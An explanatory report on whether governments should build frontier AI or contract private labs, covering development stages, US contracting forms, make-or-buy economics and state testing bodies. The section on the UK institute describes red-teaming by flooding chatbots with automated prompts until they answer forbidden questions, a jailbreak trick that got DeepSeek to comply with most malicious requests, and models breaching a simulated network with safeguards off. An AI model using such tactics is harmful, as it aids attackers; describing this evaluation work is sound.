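# Should governments build frontier AI themselves or contract private labs?

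## What can a government build, and what can it buy?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the best-known ones. A government has two broad ways to get that capability. With in-house development, an institution that the state owns or directs builds the model, and its staff may be civil servants or employees of a contractor hired to run the laboratory. With contracting, the state pays a private developer to provide access to a model, adapt one or do research, and the developer keeps ownership of the model.

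The choice is contentious in late 2026 partly because the US government has fallen out with one of its main AI suppliers. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of contracts, after the company sought limits on the use of its models. In June, a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) recounts both events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Some commentators, including Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), now want the state to own the companies outright. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects even a partial public stake.

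A government can combine building and buying more than that argument implies. Different organisations can carry out different steps in developing a model, so a government can decide separately whether to do each step itself or contract it out.

### From chips to a working service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after release. All six stages use computing power and skilled people.

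Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, so a state can build its own data centre, rent capacity from a cloud company, or accept computing power as a contribution. A programme with a public purpose and public management can therefore run partly on private machines, as the Genesis Mission does. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission as an Energy Department-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to its consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

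Data work involves gathering material from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful content, and labelling some of it by hand. Much of this is ordinary labour that a government can hire or contract for. Governments also hold records, such as laboratory measurements and classified files, that no vendor can sell.

In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. Pre-training has the highest barrier to entry of any stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can skip this stage by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the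 weights so that others can run and adapt it.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on specialised examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, test the result, and repeat. This takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of skilled labour. It has also become more important. According to the same review, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from model size. So an agency that did its own post-training on somebody else's base model would be doing a fair share of what makes a current model good. Distillation is a shortcut that trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and researchers have used it to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. But it requires a stronger model to exist already, so it can't advance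 the frontier.

The Energy Department is already splitting the work by stage, in a project that would be hard to classify as either building or buying. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department is developing an open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee, and that it set one deadline for outside contributions to pre-training and a later one for fine-tuning, with further rounds about every three months.

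Testing is the easiest part to separate from the rest, because a tester can work on a model that someone else trained. Relying on the developer's own results instead is cheaper, but outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models, especially those they use only internally.

Running a model requires system integration and hosting. System integration wraps the model in software, such as an interface, connections to other tools, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Hosting means running all of this on particular machines, and it matters for who controls the system. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, discusses OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", but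 OpenAI says that it serves the model only from the cloud and keeps full discretion over its safety software, including the filters. If a filter blocks a lawful use, it is unclear from the published excerpts which provision prevails. An agency that held the weights and ran them on its own hardware would avoid this problem, but it would lose the vendor's monitoring and have to arrange its own updates, without which a model quickly falls behind.

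### Six legal forms

Institutions for this work range from fully public to fully commercial. The table follows American practice, where the forms have names and rules. The entries on ownership and use describe the usual position, which the wording of a particular agreement can change in every row except the top one.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who owns the model | Who decides its use |
|---|---|---|---|
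| Civil-service unit | The state | The state | The agency, within the law |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The operator | The state or the operator, depending on the operating contract | The agency that owns the site |
| Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) | The operator | The state or the operator, depending on the sponsoring agreement | The sponsoring agency, with advice from the centre |
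| Research contract | The contractor | Usually the contractor, with negotiated rights for the state | The agency, within the negotiated terms |
| "Other transaction" agreement | The developer | Usually the developer, but open to negotiation | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Commercial licence | The developer | The developer | The agency, within the vendor's standard terms |

A civil-service unit is an ordinary part of government, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and standards. Its managers give instructions directly and must follow federal rules on hiring, pay and funding.

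The two laboratory forms exist largely to get around those rules. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment, and a company, university or nonprofit employs the staff. Los Alamos, which the government set up to develop the atomic bomb, works this way. An FFRDC is a research body that a federal agency pays for and an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for the US Congress, counts 41 of them under 12 agencies, with more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024. Agreements run for up to five years, but agencies can renew them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

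These two forms are sometimes confused because some centres, such as Los Alamos, are both. An earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020), defined FFRDCs as a type of government-owned, contractor-operated centre. The 2026 edition calls them only "contractor-operated", which seems more accurate because the original 1967 criteria accepted facilities that the government merely funded. "Government-owned, contractor-operated" describes who owns the buildings, while "FFRDC" describes a legal relationship in which the centre gets unusual access to government data and staff and in return must stay objective, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsor.

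In practice the sponsor sets the goals and the centre works out how to reach them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, cites the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as an example. The California Institute of Technology manages the laboratory, and NASA sets its strategic direction. When NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, it assigned the laboratory to build and operate the rover.

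Two FFRDC rules look awkward for a frontier AI laboratory. First, before founding a centre, an agency must establish that neither government nor the private sector can meet the need as effectively. Companies already sell frontier models, so the case would have to rest on something they do not sell, perhaps full control over use or training on classified data. Second, the National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* includes the 1967 guidelines, which exclude organisations engaged primarily in routine testing, routine services or production. An FFRDC could plausibly train and study a model, but serving it every day to a large share of the federal workforce looks more like a routine service, which another body might have to provide.

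Under a research contract, the state pays for a piece of work rather than sponsoring an institution. Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, lets an agency negotiate its own terms on data, transparency and permitted uses. Tillipman notes that agencies often avoid this path for AI because it is slow and involves a lot of procedure.

An "other transaction" is an agreement outside ordinary procurement rules, mainly for research and prototypes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, no statute or regulation defines the term, and in practice people define it as something other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. That is a little misleading, because the agreement still binds both sides. The Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the parties can negotiate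 clauses that are compulsory in ordinary procurement, such as those on audits, intellectual property and termination. The Pentagon used this form in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A commercial licence, under Part 12 of the same regulation, is the most common way for federal agencies to get AI. The agency buys what other customers buy, on roughly the same terms, including the vendor's usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money. Many agencies make no separate purchase and just switch on an AI feature in office software they already license, so the old agreement governs the new tool. The opposite of a usage restriction is an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows.

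The state's control generally decreases down the table, but not evenly. An agency that bargains hard could get wider rights from an "other transaction" than from a commercial licence for the same model. And an agency with an all-lawful-uses clause might have less practical control than the clause implies if the vendor hosts the model.

### Three ambitions

People debating "government AI" conflate three different aims, and much of their disagreement seems to come from having different ones in mind.

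The most modest aim is to test other people's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and researches their risks, works at this level, as does CAISI. The laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists mostly belongs here too. It would develop evaluations, support standards and study security, and might train small models as experiments. The Federation estimates that evaluation needs millions of dollars of computing a year, while building an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. An expanded AISI would serve this aim well, but it would not give a government a model of its own.

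A more ambitious option is to train useful models that stay behind the frontier. Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight foundation model for scientific research, is a possible example. Such a model can be worth building without matching the best commercial product if it handles data that the government will not send to a vendor or does a specialised job well. Open weights and distillation help a great deal at this level.

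Training a frontier model, by contrast, calls for something like a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three ways the United States could create one: nationalise existing developers, start an independent government project, or form a public-private partnership. The project it describes also aims for unilateral American control over AI development worldwide, and Barnett and Scher consider the whole strategy unacceptably dangerous. A government could instead train a frontier model for its own use without racing for global control, which would weaken some of the objections to that strategy. Other objections would still apply, because a model that its developers cannot control is dangerous whatever its purpose.

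Most countries face a more basic obstacle. Shen (2026) argues in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI* that Australia cannot "brute force" its way to frontier capability. Because the frontier moves, a state that reached it would also have to keep paying for new chips, training runs and staff to stay there. None of this counts against a testing institute, but a government's success in recruiting a few dozen excellent researchers to one is weak evidence that it could staff a frontier laboratory.

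A government needs to test frontier AI whether it builds it or buys it. Even if it only buys, it needs enough technical staff to specify what it wants, test what it gets and refuse it if necessary. The FFRDC rules already require something similar, since a sponsoring agency must have the expertise to review its centre's performance.

### What to compare

Three of the five criteria for this choice are cost, people and speed. Cost has to cover the whole life of a model, including hosting and replacement, because comparisons that count only the training run make in-house development look cheaper than it is. People means whether an institution can hire and keep the few researchers who know how to do this work. Speed is the time from a decision to a working model, which matters more than usual here because a two-year delay can leave a frontier project behind the frontier.

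Accountability concerns who can inspect the work, and who answers to legislators, courts and the public when it goes wrong. The last criterion, safety priorities, concerns whether a developer keeps its commitments on testing, research and restricted uses when they conflict with what the government wants. The danger for a contractor is displacement, in which it changes its safety commitments or research because a government customer wants something else. A state laboratory reports to a minister or an agency head, who can want the same things and has more direct means of getting them.

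## When does economic theory favour building over buying?

Economists call this a make-or-buy decision. In theory, if a government could write a contract covering everything it cared about, it could offer the same terms to its own employees or to a company and get the same result. Ownership matters when the contract is incomplete, meaning that it cannot specify in advance everything important about the work. Whoever owns the facility normally decides what to do about anything the contract doesn't cover.

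Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) built the standard model of this choice in *The Proper Scope of Government*. They had prisons in mind, but their model also applies, imperfectly, to an AI laboratory.

### The model

A manager runs a facility for the government and can make two kinds of effort. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but does b(e) of damage to quality, as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Effort i produces quality improvements worth B(i) after any extra running costs. The manager bears the cost of the effort itself, e + i. Both sides can see what the manager does, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract can't reward or forbid either kind of effort.

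Under contracting, the manager owns the facility, so they can cut costs without asking anyone and keep all the savings. But the government won't pay extra for an improvement until the two sides agree a new price. Hart and colleagues assume that the manager and the government split the gain equally.

If the government owns the facility, the manager needs its permission for both kinds of change, which together produce a net gain of c(e) − b(e) + B(i). The manager's bargaining position is weaker here because the government could hire somebody else to carry out part of the idea. L measures how hard the manager is to replace, from 0 (the government can get the whole gain without them) to 1 (it can get none). The two sides bargain only over the share L of the net gain and split it equally, so the manager gets L/2 of the net gain.

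Managers add effort until one more unit of it brings them exactly one unit of gain. Writing c′(e) for the saving from one more unit of effort, and similarly for b and B, gives these conditions:

| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | B′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ B′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (L/2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (L/2) × B′(i) = 1 |

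A private owner cuts costs too hard because the resulting damage falls on the government. They also do too little to improve quality, because half of the gain goes to the government. A public manager takes the damage into account, but gets such a small share of any gain that they do too little to cut costs or improve quality. Costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

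"Ownership" here means the right to decide how the facility runs. Hart and colleagues treat a prison as private if a company has bought the right to operate it, even if the state owns the building. By that test, a government-owned, contractor-operated AI laboratory counts as in-house only to the extent that changes in how it trains and tests its models need the agency's approval.

### A worked example

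Suppose c(e) = 4√e, B(i) = 4√i and L = 0.5, and each unit saved does t units of damage, so b = t × c. The units are arbitrary.

The private owner adds cost-cutting effort e until another unit saves only the 1 it costs. Another unit saves 2/√e, so the owner stops at e = 4, which saves 8, does 8t of damage and costs 4. Another unit of quality effort i adds 2/√i of value, but the owner gets half of that and so stops at i = 1, which produces an improvement worth 4 at a cost of 1. The two sides' combined surplus is (8 − 8t − 4) + (4 − 1), or 7 − 8t.

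The public manager gets a quarter of each net gain. They stop cutting costs when √e = (1 − t)/2, which adds 1.75(1 − t)² to the surplus after the cost of effort. They stop improving quality at i = 0.25, which adds 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The total is 1.75(1 − t)² + 1.75.

| Damage per unit saved (t) | Ideal | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 0.8 | 4.16 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
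| 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.75 |

The two routes do equally well at t ≈ 0.63, and above that the public route does better. When cost-cutting does little damage, the private owner's eagerness to cut is mostly a good thing, and the private owner also does more to improve quality. But the private owner cuts just as much when t is high as when it is zero, so the damage grows quickly as t rises. The public manager never achieves very much, but cuts less as the damage gets worse.

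The crossing point of 0.63 depends a lot on L, so it isn't an estimate of anything about AI. If the public manager is impossible to replace (L = 1), they put as much effort into quality as a private owner would, and the public route is better from t = 1/3. The model is useful for identifying which quantities to look for: how much damage cost-cutting does, how much innovation is worth, and how weak public incentives are.

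Even a very detailed contract can leave a lot of room for damage. The accreditation standards for American prisons had 463 items, but they typically required a written policy on a subject without saying what the policy should be. ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, had a contract that specified what types of workers to hire, but it was still able to hire guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses without breaching the contract. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues had only a few such cases and found no systematic evidence on quality, so these examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

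### Hold-up and probity

A buyer that cannot switch supplier faces another problem, which economists call hold-up. If circumstances change and the buyer needs something the contract doesn't cover, the supplier can charge heavily for agreeing to it. Hart and colleagues imagine a privatised State Department whose contract sets out a policy towards each country. The government would have to pay the contractor every time it wanted to change one of those policies. Their more extreme example is a company that owns the nuclear arsenal. A general can also betray the state, but the government can fire a general on suspicion alone, whereas it would have to wait for a contractor to clearly breach its contract, which might be too late.

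A government's exposure to hold-up over AI depends on what it uses the model for. Several companies sell frontier models, so an agency that uses one to summarise documents could switch fairly easily. Switching would be harder after the agency had adapted a model to classified data and built other software around it, or if one company got well ahead of the rest. A developer is also exposed if it builds a special version for a single government customer, and it may invest less because it can't sell that version elsewhere. A state laboratory could be held up too, by a few irreplaceable researchers threatening to leave. A high L means that a public manager is hard to replace, which improves the manager's incentives but also gives them bargaining power.

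In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), Oliver Williamson, an economist who did much to develop this field, gave a different reason for keeping some work inside government. Tasks such as diplomacy require what he called probity, which roughly means loyalty and integrity in carrying out the state's business. He worried more that a private foreign ministry might slant its reports or serve someone else's interests than that it would overcharge. He argued that weak financial incentives, secure jobs and extensive procedure, which an efficiency expert might want to remove, are useful in a foreign ministry because they give staff little to gain from disloyalty.

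Williamson still regarded a public bureau as a last resort. Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that his framework is underdeveloped, deals mostly with sovereign administration and does not suit many other public services. That limit is useful for AI, because probity is a serious concern if a model analyses intelligence or advises on the use of force, where a hidden bias or an outside loyalty could do great harm, but has little bearing on a model that helps an agency write software.

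### What American cities do

In *Contracting for Government Services*, Levin and Tadelis (2007) studied whether governments act as if contracting problems matter, by looking at how 1,043 US cities provided services ranging from policing to rubbish collection. In their theory, which is simpler than the one above, a city can either pay employees for their time, which is inefficient, or pay a contractor to meet performance requirements, which cost money to write and enforce. The harder the requirements are to write and enforce, the more a city should do itself.

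To measure that difficulty, they asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard it was to monitor quality, how unpredictable the work was, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. They combined the ratings into one index and compared it with survey data on how each city provided each service, allowing for differences between cities such as size and region.

Cities used at least some private contracting for about 20% of the services they provided. A service one standard deviation harder to contract for was at least eight percentage points less likely to be private, a drop of roughly 40%. Cities were also more likely to keep a service in-house when residents cared more about its quality. Nearly 90% of cities used their own employees for policing, while private firms did more than 80% of vehicle towing. Experience also seemed to matter, since a city was three to five percentage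 points more likely to privatise any given service for each other service it had privatised. This fits the managers' view that writing and running contracts takes practice.

This is decent evidence that the theory describes real choices, but weaker evidence that the choices are right. Levin and Tadelis had no measure of service quality, and they say their data cannot establish whether contracting caused the lower spending per person in cities that contracted more. They also could not separate hold-up from poor monitoring, because the three difficulties were so closely correlated. Little of what a city does resembles frontier research, where the product changes every few months.

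Two of their findings still suggest lessons for AI. Cities often bought legal services even though these were hard to specify, probably because lawyers usually charge for time instead of results. A government could likewise pay a developer for a stated amount of safety work, though it would still have to judge its quality. The smallest cities responded to difficult contracts mainly by turning to other public agencies, presumably because they were too small to do the work themselves. A small country might similarly prefer using an ally's public model to building its own.

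### Frontier AI in the model

Hart and colleagues thought that governments should buy weapons because innovation is extremely important and, although cutting costs can damage a weapon's quality, the buyer can require it to pass well-specified performance tests. Frontier AI capabilities look similar, since progress is fast and valuable, and an agency can test whether a model does a task by giving it the task. The case for buying AI is in some ways stronger than the case for buying weapons, because their economic model assumes that the government is the only customer. AI companies have many others, so their incentive to improve a product doesn't depend on splitting the gain with one agency.

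Safety looks more like prison staffing. A lab could cut costs by shortening the tests before a release, spending less on security, or moving chips from safety research to training. A contract can list tests that a developer must run, but it's much harder to specify how thoroughly the testers should look for a problem that nobody has seen before, or what the developer should do with an ambiguous result. The list would also go out of date, because procurement often moves more slowly than the technology (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of how AI firms see the Pentagon as a customer, found that lengthy and confusing performance specifications were costly and risky for the firms, so a government that tried to cover everything in the contract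 might end up with fewer bidders.

So safety favours building and capability favours buying, but only approximately, because some safety work is itself innovation. A new method for detecting deception in an AI system improves quality, and in the economic model private owners have a stronger incentive to produce such improvements, provided somebody will pay for them. The argument for building applies mainly to care, such as finishing the tests and delaying a release when they go badly.

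Nobody has measured t for frontier AI, and it may lie outside the range the model allows. Hart and colleagues assume that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves, so t is at most 1. But skipping a few weeks of testing could plausibly cause harm worth far more than the time saved. The theoretical case for building is strongest when t is above 1. A public manager then has no reason to pursue the cut, because the government would refuse it. A private developer under contract could make the cut unless the government found out in time and paid it not to.

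Hart and colleagues show that private provision can be ideal when customers choose their own suppliers and can judge quality, because a supplier that cuts corners loses business. But customers can judge whether a model writes good code far more easily than whether it is safe, and many of the people whom an accident would hurt aren't customers at all. Competition could therefore favour labs that move fast over those that take care. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this part of its case for a public-private project led by the US and its allies, while conceding that the project would be more bureaucratic than the market. However, it expects the safety benefit to come from a clear lead over rivals, which a state laboratory in a close race wouldn't have.

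The model also assumes that the government can see the damage from a cost cut, even if it couldn't prove it in court. With frontier AI, it may not be able to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that audits require deep technical specialisation and often sustained access to non-public model details and internal processes, and doubts that governments could do most of this work themselves. Owning the laboratory would give the government access but not expertise, and officials who can't recognise a dangerous shortcut will approve it for the savings.

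The other is L. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, which ought to give a state laboratory nearly as strong an incentive to innovate as a private one. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes this reasoning, arguing that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights and because the government is more willing to cover their overspending (a "soft budget constraint"). If that's correct, hiring irreplaceable people won't be enough to make a state laboratory innovative.

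### Caring suppliers and careless governments

In the model, the private owner cares only about money and the government cares about the whole of society. Both assumptions may be wrong for frontier AI.

Suppose that a private developer treats half of the damage from cost-cutting as its own loss. In the worked example, it then cuts costs less as t rises, and the private surplus becomes 7 − 8t + 3t². This is higher than the public surplus for every t from 0 to 1. At t = 0.8, the private surplus rises from 0.6 to 2.52, compared with a public surplus of 1.82. So a supplier that sincerely cares about the damage can reverse the result, even if it cares less than society would like. But the buyer would be relying on a concern that the contract doesn't secure and that could change with the company's leadership or finances.

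Suppose instead that the supplier is the ordinary selfish kind and the government ignores the damage completely, perhaps because it is in a race with another country. In the example, the public surplus becomes 3.5 − 2t, which still beats the private route once t passes about 0.58. The public manager gains so little from cutting costs that they do little of it even when nobody would object. Much of the protection therefore comes from this weak incentive, which is a bit embarrassing for advocates of public ownership.

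A government in a hurry would presumably not accept that. Running the laboratory in-house lets it order dangerous shortcuts as well as veto them. If it made its manager cut costs as hard as a private owner would, while the incentive to improve quality stayed weak, the surplus would be 5.75 − 8t, which is lower than under the private route at every value of t.

Corruption and patronage can bias the choice between building and buying. In an extension of their model, Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician contracts out too much, because a company will pay more for a contract than a manager will for an insecure public job. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs keeps too much in-house. Both pressures are familiar, from AI companies that lobby for contracts and from legislators who want a national laboratory in their district.

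A contractor that owns its model can refuse an order to lower its standards, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it sought to keep limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The same bargaining power makes hold-up possible. Under Williamson's framework, a supplier's refusal to follow a lawful instruction would be a hazard, at least for sovereign tasks, but someone who thinks the government undervalues safety would see it as a useful check. Which view is right depends on whose judgement about safety is better in the case at hand, and economics can't settle that.

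## What have governments built so far?

Several governments have set up bodies that test AI, and several have paid for language models of their own. None has publicly released a model that matched the best in the world when it came out. The closest was probably an Emirati model from 2023, and the gap in computing power has grown a lot since then.

### Testing other people's models

The UK's AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)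 reports. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, briefs policymakers and researches safeguards. It says it has also given out more than £15 million in research grants. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wants it to help shape technical standards too. AISI doesn't train frontier models or have regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. Its testing therefore teaches the British state a lot about what these models can do but much less about how to make one, though staff who used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind bring some of that knowledge with them.

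AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. One method is to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answers a question it should refuse. The institute's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team reports such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem. In April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its results six days after the model was announced.

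Its cyber tests have become harder because models keep passing them. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then spent five months on a tougher test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for the model to find, whereas in this one the institute planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

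| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

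These results don't show that anyone with a subscription can break into a real company. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is still strong evidence that a government body can do technical work that matters to the leading companies. AISI concluded that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so the company's rating now has outside support.

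The test also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which gave AISI access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Other governments can also interfere with such access. IPPR's *Locked in* reports that the United States has asked labs to withhold new models from AISI.

America's equivalent is much smaller. The Commerce Department set up what is now CAISI in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and narrowed its focus to national security and foreign AI in June 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the administration asks CAISI to bring expertise into government, develop evaluations and standards, monitor progress in AI and share its findings. It doesn't train frontier models either. Its best-known results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers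 used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test.

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of that, and the rest is one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people at most, and fewer if CAISI also bought computing power. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. That is close to the $26 million the think tank considers enough for basic evaluations and standards, but far below the $84 million it thinks CAISI needs to carry out its full remit.

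The British £360 million appears to cover several years, so comparing it with CAISI's annual budget exaggerates the difference. The difference is still large. The Institute for Progress calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does, it would spend $850 million a year.

A small testing body leaves the rest of government poorly informed. When Anthropic released Mythos, the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model, although a British institute had already published its findings. A government needs to be better prepared than this to be an informed buyer, and the preparation would cost very little compared with a frontier model.

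### Models paid for with public money

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best-documented models from a public institution. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the parameters, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Few commercial developers are this open. The developers also excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including material collected before the opt-out.

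Public money paid for the staff and the Alps supercomputer. Pre-training the larger version took about 6 million hours of advanced chip time, according to the developers' technical report. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $12 million. The whole project cost more, because this figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and later training.

The larger version averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a free model of the same size. That's a respectable result for a first attempt by two universities, but Meta had released its model 14 months earlier, and it wasn't Meta's largest.

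The United Arab Emirates got closer to the frontier. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it for about 7 million chip-hours on computers rented from Amazon. Its scores on common benchmarks fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The developers judged it one of the three best language models in the world, though GPT-4, released six months earlier, was clearly better.

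In December 2024, Japan's National Institute of Informatics released a 172-billion-parameter model from its LLM-jp project, trained with publicly funded computing power. The institute reported that the model beat GPT-3.5, which was then about two years old, on Japanese-language benchmarks.

Training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, allows a rough comparison between these projects and the leading companies' models. A common rule of thumb is that it equals 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text). Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The table shows the same calculation for the other two projects and compares each project with a leading company's model of the time. Epoch AI, a research group,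 estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, and Meta disclosed the one for Llama.

| State-backed model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Company model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Sept 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4: 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Dec 2024 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 17 |
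| Apertus 70B | Sept 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ | 80 |

Over two years, the state-backed projects' training compute stayed within a factor of three of one another, while the leading companies increased theirs more than twentyfold. Compute isn't the same as capability, and much of Grok 4's went to post-training, so the last column doesn't show that a model is "80 times worse". But it does suggest that these governments made little progress while the frontier advanced.

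The gap has grown since the releases. If Apertus was level with a mid-sized Meta model from July 2024, the 2025 version is now more than two years behind the best models, which can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Open-weight models don't have to be this far behind. The AI Security Institute found that two leading ones from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that wants an open-weight model to run on its own machines can therefore get a more capable one by downloading it than by repeating what Switzerland did. However, it may not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, which is a decent argument for paying for a domestic one.

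Small budgets probably explain most of the gap. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a national language model. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European organisations, started in 2025 with €37.4 million, of which the EU provided €20.6 million. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions. None of these projects tried to reach the frontier, so their results are little evidence of what a state laboratory could do with a frontier-sized budget. They show that public institutions can run a large training project competently, and that governments have so far been unwilling to pay for a much larger one.

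### The Genesis Mission

The United States has the supercomputers and scientific staff to attempt something bigger. Its largest public AI programme for science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its computers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform for training scientific models and building AI agents that help with research. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission.

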